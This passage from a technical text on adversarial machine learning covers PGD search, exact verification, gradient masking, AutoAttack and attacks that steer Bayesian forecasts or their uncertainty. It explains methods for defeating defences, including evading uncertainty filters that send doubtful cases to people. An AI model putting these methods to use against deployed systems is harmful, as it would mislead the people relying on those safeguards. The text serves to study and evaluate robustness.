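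Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe an idealised search that follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. The possible starting points divide into regions, and every start in a region leads to the same stationary point. Some stationary points are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some directions.

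### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters for neural networks. They took five images from collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each one until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the searches ended at inputs about as far apart as random points in the ball. The loss seemed to have many local maxima of nearly equal height.

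This led to the conjecture that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The conjecture came with the caveat that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might still exist.

Even 100,000 restarts can miss a higher maximum if few starting points lead to it. The experiment would miss it less than 1% of the time if one start in 20,000 leads there, but 90% of the time if only one in a million does. Regions that small arise easily in high dimensions. For example, a region that covers half the allowed range of 20 pixels and the full range of all the others fills a millionth of the ball.

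Later work narrowed the conjecture. It holds fairly well for networks with informative gradients, and even Auto-PGD did only slightly more damage on average than the best fixed version of PGD. It fails for models whose gradients mislead the search, and it does not cover attackers who maximise something other than the usual loss.

### How a verifier finds the exact answer

For small networks, a program called a verifier can take a feasible set and a property, such as "the label stays the same", and either find an input in the set that breaks the property or prove that none exists. Checking whether the loss stays below each of a series of thresholds would narrow down the worst-case loss.

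Many of these networks consist of linear layers and ReLUs, units that turn a number z into max(0, z). If we knew which ReLUs were on (z above zero) and which were off, the whole network would be linear and the worst case easy to compute. Mixed-integer programming makes these choices explicit. Suppose z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Give the ReLU a switch s that must be 0 or 1, and require its output a to satisfy

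a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These conditions force a = z when s = 1 and a = 0 when s = 0. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switches and inputs together.

With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on/off settings, so the solver has to rule out most of them without trying them. Branch-and-bound does this with bounds that are quick to compute. For example, suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) from a change d between −0.1 and 0.1, and the label flips if the output exceeds 0.15. Each ReLU can reach 0.1, so a crude bound on the output is 0.2, which is too high to rule out a flip. If the problem is split at d = 0, one of the ReLUs is off on each side, so the output is at most 0.1 and the label is safe. A verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every piece safe, found an input that flips the label or run out of time.

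### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the exact worst case for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can encode any such list. Let each input xᵢ lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each clause, count how many of its three parts are false and call the count n. Then ReLU(n − 2) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the first output be

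y₁ = 1 − the sum of ReLU(n − 2) over all clauses,

which equals 1 if every clause holds. The inputs could also take values like 0.5, which are neither true nor false, so a second output penalises these:

y₂ = the sum of xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all variables.

This is zero if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The difference y₁ − y₂ is at most 1, and it can reach 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. An algorithm that always finds the largest value of y₁ − y₂ in the L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, …, 0.5) could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT.

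The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built on this principle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that half encode satisfiable formulas and half encode unsatisfiable ones, so the organisers know the right answers in advance. This kind of hardness concerns the worst networks anyone could build, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

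### How many bad inputs PGD misses

The same competition allows a direct comparison between PGD and exact methods. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that searches for bad inputs with PGD and then attempts a quick proof, so all the bad inputs it found came from PGD. The table compares its count with that of α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that won.

| Benchmark | Cases | Bad inputs found, α,β-CROWN | Bad inputs found, PGD | Proved safe | Unresolved |
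|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 47 | 38 | 139 | 0 |
| Safety of control systems (cersyve) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 127 | 126 | 25 | 28 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 33 | 33 | 127 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | 60 | 11 | 11 | 27 | 22 |

On the collision-avoidance networks, PGD missed 9 of the 47 bad cases. These networks have only five inputs, and the properties cover broad ranges of flight conditions, so a bad region can be far from where a search starts. SobolBox, an entry that uses no gradients, found 42 of the 47. It spreads test points evenly over the feasible set and refines the promising ones, which is practical with five inputs but not with the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph.

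PGD did almost as well as the verifier on the image classifiers, but the comparison favors PGD more than it appears to. The unresolved cases may contain bad inputs that both methods missed. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark also deliberately kept some cases with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, and presumably knew of those examples because an attack had found them. However, SuperSimple is a minimal baseline, and a more thorough PGD search might have closed part of the gap on ACAS Xu.

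Verifiers can now handle networks far larger than these aircraft controllers, but not reliably, and exact verification of a large language model is still a long way off. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, and three tools settled every case within the limit of roughly two minutes. For the CIFAR-100 networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the cases at up to 100 seconds each. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its test cases change only a single pixel. Architecture also matters. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters, because their proposers shrank them to make them easier to verify.

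Bugs in a verifier's code can also make its answers wrong. Among the leading entries, Ladner and colleagues recorded one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or missing a required counterexample. To catch false proofs, they use the SoundnessBench benchmark, whose networks contain planted bad inputs that PGD has trouble finding. So the isolated maxima in Mądry and colleagues' caveat can exist, at least in networks built to have them.

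### Gradients that mislead the search

A bad search most often makes a model look better than it is because of gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead to bad inputs that still exist. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) gives a clear case with support vector machines. The classifiers score an input by its closeness to training points, measured as exp(−γ × squared distance). A larger γ makes each point's influence fade faster with distance. At a distance of 0.1, the influence is 0.37 when γ is 100 and about 10⁻⁴⁴ when γ is 10,000.

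On a small dataset with two covariates, γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both gave 100% test accuracy. With γ = 100, the search moved two test points across the decision boundary. With γ = 10,000, the same points moved away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it. Han and Rubinstein present a large γ as a defence. It stops or slows this search, but the result doesn't show that the boundary is further from the data, and an attacker can look for it by other means.

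Masking can happen without changing any of the model's decisions. Multiplying all of a neural network's class scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same, because the highest score is still the highest. But if the correct class led by 0.5, it now leads by 500, and the probability of the runner-up falls to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the correct class's probability) is then also zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

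*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three kinds of defence that necessarily mask gradients. One kind "shatters" the gradient by including an operation with no useful slope. Suppose the running example rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1 before predicting. Small changes then have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A search with an L∞ budget of 0.1 stays at (0.5, 0), where the loss against an outcome of 0 is 0.25. But an attacker can leave out the rounding when computing gradients. The search then reaches (0.6, −0.1), which rounding does not change, and the loss is 0.64, the same as without the defence.

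Other defences add randomness to the network or its input, so the gradient changes each time it is computed. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, and a hundred draws cut the noise by a factor of ten. A third group feeds the output of one computation into the next many times over, which makes gradients vanish or explode. If each round halves the gradient, less than a millionth of a billionth of it is left after 50 rounds. The attacker then needs to rewrite the problem so that gradients don't pass through every round.

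*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used these tricks against published defences. It examined nine from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. None had a proof, but all were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The attacks stayed within the budgets that the defenders had chosen, so the bad inputs had existed before the new attacks found them.

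Even with good gradients, a search that takes too few steps can make a predictor look more robust than it is. Liang and colleagues found that even long runs of Auto-PGD can be too short.

### A loss that rises without causing an error

A search can also find the maximum of its objective and still miss an error, because the objective is only a substitute for the error. An attacker wants a classifier to output a wrong label, but the label changes in jumps, so its gradient is useless. Most attacks therefore maximise a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that the input with the highest cross-entropy need not be misclassified, even when another allowed input is.

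Here is their example with ten classes. The first class is correct, and the attacker can reach two inputs:

| Input | Correct class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

At A the model spreads its probability across all the answers, but the right answer is still slightly more probable than any other. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and reports that the model is safe.

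The range of cross-entropy losses that can occur with either a correct or an incorrect prediction depends on the number of classes K. If the correct class wins, its probability is at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 therefore guarantees an error. A loss below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. The ambiguous range lies between log 2 and log K. It is empty with two classes and runs from 0.69 to 6.91 with 1,000 classes.

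Robey and colleagues instead propose maximising the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the input with the largest margin. They prove that if the largest possible margin is positive, the input that reaches it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists. This attack matched AutoAttack on robust classifiers for CIFAR-10.

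The theorem is about the true maximum of the margin, but gradient search may not find it. The method removes only one source of error. It also needs 999 searches per image when there are 1,000 classes.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's answer to testers who choose a weak attack, by accident or otherwise. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four:

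- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same if someone multiplies all the scores by 1,000;
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

The attacks in AutoAttack have different weaknesses, so a defence that flattens cross-entropy may still fail against the second attack, and one that masks every gradient may still fail against the fourth. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

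AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable and leave little room to choose settings that favour a defence. They also mean that the attack isn't adapted to the defence being tested. If a model masks its gradients in some new way, the three attacks that use gradients may all fail. The fourth tries random patches, which is a slow way to search thousands of pixel values.

### Reinforcement learning: robustness or a harder search?

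Zou and colleagues, whose classifiers with small, unstable gradients came up earlier, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a label at random according to its own probabilities, or half the time entirely at random, and training reinforces the picks that turn out to be right. They compared the result with ordinary supervised training of the same network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

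| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD images made for the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Last stage of AutoAttack (Square Attack) | 11.6 | 12.0 |

Comparisons make sense only within a row, since PGD had a very large L2 budget of 7.0 and AutoAttack evidently had a tighter one.

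The apparent breakthrough in the PGD row is the result of a failed search, as the row beneath it shows. Changes designed to fool the supervised network also cut the other network's accuracy to 8.3%. They came from the same kind of PGD search and left the supervised network at 5.8%, close to the 5.0% in the row above, so the budget was almost certainly the same. Bad inputs therefore existed within that budget for at least nine in ten images, but the search in the PGD row had found them for fewer than half.

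The study's measurements suggest why. During the attack, the reinforcement-learning network's gradients were about a sixth as large as the supervised network's. The cosine between its successive gradients was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the supervised network, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. An irregular loss surface can cause this, but so can steps that are too long, and a search with shorter steps might have done much better.

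Zou and colleagues correctly conclude that this training disrupts the search without removing the bad inputs. They still see a practical benefit because many evaluations use PGD by default, but that is a reason for evaluators to change the default. An attacker needs only to train a supervised copy to get around this defense. However, when they added adversarial training to both networks, the reinforcement-learning network kept a lead over the supervised one at the last stage of AutoAttack (32.4% against 19.6%), so the combination may have some real effect.

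### What the path of a search reveals

If the final accuracy can mislead, perhaps the route that the search takes is more informative. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three copies of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training. The others had adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.2, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy under PGD with three restarts was, in per cent:

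| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 68.2 |

The average loss rose similarly for both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. These curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are to be expected. Durgule contrasts the curves with the 60-point difference in accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the loss and accuracy figures come from different budgets.

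At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, so the network that did better under the larger attack had less consistent gradients. Durgule takes this as evidence that a robust model need not have smooth gradients. Given the reinforcement-learning study, another explanation is worth testing. PGD may have been less effective against that network, which would make the 68.2% figure too high. Durgule did not try AutoAttack, transferred images or gradient-free search, which could tell the two explanations apart.

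The step at which each image first fails separated the three networks best. Most images failed at once on the ordinary network, while many survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. However, this measure is close to robust accuracy, which is the share of images that survive every step, so a poor search makes both unreliable.

### Telling a weak attack from a robust model

A search that really found the worst case would obey some simple rules, because a larger feasible set contains the smaller one and the worst input is at least as bad as any other. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, each of which breaks such a rule:

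- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does more damage than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds bad inputs where gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does not lower the accuracy.
- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the second sign, lower accuracy on transferred images than under a direct gradient attack, as a strong indication of gradient masking. The reinforcement-learning classifier shows this sign, with 8.3% accuracy on transferred images and 55.8% under PGD.

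All five tests take little compute and are worth running, but passing them proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into the network and found that the five tests miss some cases of gradient masking. They object to the growing habit of treating the list as sufficient evidence that a defence is sound.

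A tester can also try to overturn the result by adding steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling, maximising the margin as well as cross-entropy, and adapting the attack to whatever is unusual in the defence, for example by averaging over its randomness or bypassing its rounding. It also helps to test the attack on problems with known answers. On a linear predictor with an L∞ budget, the search should reach the exact worst-case loss given by the dual-norm formula. On a network with planted bad inputs, it should find at least some of them.

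If the network is small enough, a verifier can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, which gradient search can't do. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images, checking a classifier trained to be provably robust. It proved that the classifier gets 60.3% of the images right under any perturbation within an L∞ budget of 2/255, and it ran out of time on another 14.3%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%. A better attack or a faster verifier could narrow that range.

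## How can inputs be chosen to steer a whole predictive distribution?

When a model predicts a whole distribution rather than a single value, an attacker has more properties to target. The attacker may want to raise the mean, make the model unsure where it should be confident, or make it confident where it should be unsure. Arce and colleagues designed gradient attacks against Bayesian models for all of these aims.

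A Bayesian model does not settle on one set of parameters. It starts from a prior distribution over the parameters γ, and the training data D turn this into a posterior distribution p(γ | D), which favours the values that fit the data well. The forecast averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, γ) p(γ | D) dγ.

This is the posterior predictive distribution. The integral seldom has a formula, so in practice software draws many parameter sets from the posterior and averages their forecasts. Linear regression with a normal prior and normal noise of known variance σ² is an exception. Its forecast is normal, with

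mean m(x) = μ·x and variance s²(x) = σ² + xᵀVx,

where μ holds the posterior means of the coefficients and V is their posterior covariance matrix. The term σ² is the noise in the outcomes. The term xᵀVx comes from uncertainty about the coefficients. It shrinks as data accumulate and grows as x moves away from the training data.

### Moving an average to a target

In a point attack, the attacker picks a function g(x, y) and a target T for its average under the forecast. If g = y, the average is the forecast's mean. If g is 1 when y exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of exceeding the threshold. Write A(x′) for the average at the altered input. The attacker wants to

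minimise J(x′) = (A(x′) − T)² over all x′ in X(x),

and the gradient is a product of two averages:

∇J = 2 (A(x′) − T) ∇A(x′).

Changing x′ can alter g itself, and it also alters the probability of each outcome. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, both effects fit into one average:

∇A(x′) = E[∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) ∇log p(y | x′, γ)],

where γ comes from the posterior and y from the forecast for that γ.

The attacker can estimate A(x′) and ∇A(x′) by sampling, but needs separate samples for each, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. If both estimates use the same samples, a batch with unusually high outcomes distorts both.

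Suppose the forecast in the running example is normal with variance 1 and mean m = −x₁ + 2x₂, and the attacker wants a mean of 3. The correct gradient is 2(m − 3)(−1, 2). If the attacker uses the same N draws for both factors, the estimate averages 2(m − 3 + m/N)(−1, 2), which is zero at m = 3N/(N + 1). The search then moves toward a mean of 2.73 with ten draws, or 1.5 with one draw. Arce and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing a fresh batch for ∇A, and then step and project as usual.

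Their formula for ∇A is a score-function estimator, which works for almost any g but is noisy. At m = −0.5, each draw gives (−1, 2) multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5, so reducing the standard error to 1% takes 22,500 draws.

Reparametrisation avoids much of this noise by writing the outcome as y = m(x′) + z, where z is standard normal noise that does not depend on x′. The slope of every draw is then exactly (−1, 2), so one draw is enough. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared the two estimators in attacks on networks that forecast share prices and electricity consumption, and reparametrisation produced the better attacks. But reparametrisation needs g to change smoothly with y, so it fails for the threshold probability, where a tiny change in y almost always leaves g the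 same.

### Moving the whole distribution

An attacker who cares about the shape of the forecast picks a target distribution q(y) and minimises the divergence from q to the forecast, or equivalently the log loss averaged over q. The gradient is

−E[ E[∇p(y | x′, γ)] / E[p(y | x′, γ)] ],

where the outer average is over outcomes y drawn from q, and the two inner averages are over parameter sets γ drawn from the posterior.

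The obvious estimate replaces each inner average with a sample average, but a ratio of sample averages is biased. For example, suppose that for some outcome y, half of the posterior's parameter sets give a density of 0.1 that rises with the covariate at a rate of 0.1. The other half give a constant density of 0.3. The correct ratio is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. An attacker who draws one parameter set gets 0.1/0.1 = 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. More draws help, but only gradually:

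| Parameter sets drawn | Average estimate of the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.306 |
| 8 | 0.276 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 |

Averaging many such estimates does not remove the bias. A thousand attackers who each draw two parameter sets would agree on about 0.375.

Arce and colleagues remove it with randomised multilevel Monte Carlo. The correct ratio is the one-draw average plus the corrections from each doubling:

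0.25 = 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.069 − 0.030 − …

The algorithm can't compute infinitely many corrections, so it picks one at random, estimates only that one, and divides the result by the probability of picking it. If correction ℓ is Δ_ℓ and its probability is ω_ℓ, the average result is the sum of ω_ℓ × Δ_ℓ/ω_ℓ, which is the sum of all the Δ_ℓ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, even though each round uses a finite number of draws.

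To estimate a correction, the algorithm draws M₀ × 2^ℓ parameter sets, where M₀ is the number used for the starting term. It computes the ratio from the full set, then computes it separately from each half and subtracts the average of those two ratios. Much of the noise cancels because the full set and the halves use the same draws.

The probabilities ω_ℓ are proportional to 2^(−τℓ), so the algorithm rarely picks the terms that need many draws. The expected number of draws is finite if τ is above 1, and is about 2.2 × M₀ when τ = 1.5. If τ is too large, the algorithm sometimes divides a correction by a tiny probability, which makes the estimate very noisy. The bias of the plain estimate roughly halves each time the number of draws doubles, so an attacker who can take thousands of draws per step may not need this method.

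### Normal targets and normal forecasts

If the target is normal with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², and the forecast at x′ is normal with mean m and variance s², the divergence has a closed form:

½ log(s²/σ_A²) + (σ_A² + (μ_A − m)²)/(2s²) − ½.

Both m and s² depend on x′. In the linear regression above, the middle term is a ratio of two quadratic functions of x′, and such ratios are generally not convex.

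A regression with a single covariate x shows that the divergence need not be convex in the input. Suppose the coefficient has posterior mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The forecast then has mean 0 and variance 1 + x². If the attacker wants a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, the divergence is zero at both x = 1.73 and x = −1.73, because the forecast's variance increases as x moves away from 0 in either direction. At x = 0 the divergence is 0.81, so it is not convex. The gradient there is also zero, so a search started at that point would not move, and the attacker needs a random start.

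When the noise variance is also unknown, the forecast follows a t-distribution. The divergence between two t-distributions has no closed form, so the attacker has to estimate it by sampling.

### When can an attacker add variance?

Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the variance of a forecast while keeping its mean. Their simulated regression has two independent covariates and a noise term, each with variance 1, and 1,000 observations, 700 of them for training. For an input at distance r from the centre of the data, uncertainty about the coefficients adds only about r²/700 to the forecast's variance. Raising that variance from 1 to 4 would therefore require an input about 46 standard deviations from the centre.

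They therefore generated a dataset of ten observations, for which the added variance is roughly r²/11 and a distance of 5.7 would be enough. Most of the altered inputs moved away from the training data, as the formula predicts. But a budget of 1 was too small to reach the target from (0.43, 0.33), a point among the data.

Strong correlation between covariates also helps the attacker. If two covariates almost always rise and fall together, even a large sample contains little information about what happens when they move apart. With a correlation of about 0.99 and 1,000 observations, an attack with a budget of 2 raised the variance, whereas the same attack on uncorrelated data did not. The effect must have been small, because by the variance formula a move of length 2 in the most favourable direction adds only about 0.05 to a noise variance of 1. The attack also shifted the mean, which the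 attacker did not want.

In the regression that Arce and colleagues study, the noise is the same everywhere, so changing the covariates cannot influence the noise part of the variance, as they say. If the noise depends on the input, as with the grain bags whose value has variance x², no amount of data protects the forecast. The networks that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked output a standard deviation for each forecast, computed from the past values, so an attacker can change it directly.

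### Three regressions on real data

Arce and colleagues also attacked linear regressions fitted to the quality scores of 4,898 white wines, the heating loads of 768 building designs and the median house values of 20,640 Californian housing districts. In the point attack, the target was twice the average outcome in the training data. In the distribution attack, the target was a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original forecast.

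The table gives the point attack's root-mean-square distance from its target and the root-mean-square prediction error it causes. The last column gives the divergence that remains after the distribution attack.

| Dataset and L2 budget | Distance to target | Prediction error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, no attack | 5.94 | 0.90 | 20.02 |
| Wine, 0.2 | 4.07 | 2.04 | 11.31 |
| Wine, 0.5 | 1.39 | 4.75 | 8.41 |
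| Energy, no attack | 5.96 | 0.80 | 31.51 |
| Energy, 0.2 | 4.94 | 1.38 | 24.44 |
| Energy, 0.5 | 3.52 | 2.90 | 15.84 |
| Housing, no attack | 2.27 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Housing, 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.31 | 0.82 |
| Housing, 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.37 | 0.89 |

Moving a forecast closer to the attacker's target does not necessarily increase its error. In the housing data, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.5 brings the forecast almost exactly to the target but hardly changes the error, because the attacker is trying only to reach the target. An attacker who wanted the largest possible error could presumably have caused a much larger one with the same budget.

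The housing divergence stays at about 0.8 for a similar reason. If an attack matches the target mean exactly but leaves the variance at a quarter of the target, the closed-form divergence is 0.81. So these attacks probably moved the mean almost all the way to the target and barely changed the variance, as expected with so many observations. The slight rise from 0.82 to 0.89 is within the reported uncertainty.

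### The winery again

The rating agency's model is a Bayesian neural network with three hidden neurons. It forecasts a wine's quality y from eleven chemical measurements, and the profit on a bottle is exp(y²/100) minus the cost of production. Unaltered measurements give an expected profit of about 1.4. The full search raised this to the winery's target of 3 with a budget of 0.5. A one-step sign attack needed a larger budget and was less stable, perhaps because a single step of fixed size can easily overshoot the target.

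In a second attack, with a budget of 0.7, the winery tries to double the forecast's mean and quadruple its variance. The predicted probability that the wine scores above 7.5 rises from almost zero to more than 0.9.

These targets are unrealistic. Ignoring costs, a value of 3 requires a quality of about 10.5, but the scores in the data run from 3 to 8. An agency that checked whether its forecasts were possible would notice this, and it might notice the altered inputs too. At a budget of 0.3, the published attack lowers one measurement from 0.006 to −0.127. All eleven original values lie between 0 and 1, so they have probably been rescaled to that range, in which case the winery is declaring a value below any in the data. Limiting each covariate to its observed range would have prevented this but weakened the attack.

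As expected, the L1 norm concentrated the attack on fewer measurements. With an L2 budget of 0.3 the attack changed all eleven, while with an L1 budget of 0.3 it changed six and put 86% of the total change into two of them. Arce and colleagues suggest that a defender could use such a result to decide which measurements to verify.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

An attacker who knew only the seven most informative measurements missed the winery's target value by 0.43 at a budget of 0.5, less than a third of the error for an attacker who knew only the seven least informative. The distribution attack showed the same pattern, and only the attacker with the least informative measurements did much worse than one with full knowledge, ending with a divergence of 19.63. With small budgets, the attacker who knew the seven most informative measurements did slightly better than the one who knew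 everything. Either the fully informed search missed better inputs or the difference is noise.

The results were different in the simulated regression, where the attacker had a fresh dataset from the same source and a different prior. Attacks on the mean worked as well as they did with full knowledge up to a budget of about 0.3, and less well beyond that. Attacks meant to quadruple the variance failed at every budget. This is probably because any dataset from the same source gives roughly the same coefficients, whereas the variance depends on where the victim's own training inputs lie.

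Arce and colleagues take this failure as a sign that secrecy can help a defender. The winery results are less encouraging, since three of the four partly informed attackers still steered the whole distribution well. An attacker who is unsure which model is in use can also attack an average of several candidates, weighted by how likely each seems to be the real one.

### Attacks on a model's confidence

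As a safeguard, many systems accept only confident predictions and send the rest to a person. For a classifier, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is high when the model spreads probability over many classes.

Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested whether entropy could separate them from the letters in notMNIST. Without an attack, entropy separated them well, being low for digits and high for letters. The attacker tried to reverse this by pushing predictions for digits toward equal probability for all ten classes and using the distribution attack to push predictions for letters toward certainty about one class. An L2 budget of 0.5 raised the entropy of digits so much that entropy was almost useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but the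 same budget also nearly erased the difference.

Confident errors are more dangerous than needless doubt because they pass a safeguard that checks uncertainty. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) introduces PGD+, an attack designed to cause them. Its first 40 steps aim to make the network's prediction wrong, and the next 40 aim to lower the network's uncertainty, always keeping the altered image within the same distance of the original. The attack uses the network's first prediction in place of the true label.

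They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If every attacked image is misclassified, a perfect filter scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%. These are the scores on MNIST:

| How the network approximates the posterior | One-step attack | PGD | PGD+ |
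|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Variational inference over parameters | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Variational inference over functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at each prediction and uses the variation among the predictions to estimate uncertainty. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

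Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still does better than random at detection on MNIST, so Feng and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that detection fails for every method. On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, its score drops to 41.3% under PGD+. The other methods mostly reject clean images and keep the attacked ones.

Ordinary PGD is designed only to change the predicted label, but it also defeated most of these filters. Repeatedly raising the loss on the correct label can push an input deep into the region of a wrong label, where the network is confident. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports the same effect for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three strong attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 lowered both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions on most of 16 datasets.

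This does not always happen. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), PGD and a one-step attack made a network misclassify an image but left it much less certain, so a filter would have caught the error. Neither attack was designed to keep the uncertainty low, however, so this result shows little about an attacker who knows of the filter. Networks with adversarial training fall in between. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measured how often such a network is less certain about a randomly chosen error than about a randomly chosen correct answer, which would be 50% by chance. On small photographs, the figure fell from 87% without an attack to 78% under 100 steps of PGD.

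An attacker can also disguise images that belong to none of the model's classes. Feng and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing and lowered the network's uncertainty about the clothing. The filter's score fell from about 84% to between 15% and 47%, depending on the method. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, an L2 change of up to 8.4 on these images. This may be why they found it easier than Arce and colleagues to lower uncertainty about images from outside the model's classes.

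### Do Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks?

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian networks are naturally robust because averaging over the posterior cancels the gradients an attacker needs. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) gave an early version of the argument, and Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) turned it into a theorem in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

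Suppose every training input has x₂ = 0 and the outcome is −x₁. The predictor −x₁ + bx₂ then fits the data perfectly for any b. With a normal prior centred on zero, the posterior for b is still centred on zero, because the data contain no information about b. Each predictor drawn from the posterior has a slope in x₂ that an attacker can exploit, but slopes b and −b are equally likely, so the averaged prediction is −x₁ and changing x₂ does not affect it.

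Realistic images may occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network that is exactly right everywhere on this surface has no loss gradient along it, so any gradient must point off the surface, where there are no training data. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide Bayesian networks, this off-surface gradient averages to exactly zero at points on the surface, if the surface is a flat subspace and the average is taken over the true posterior.

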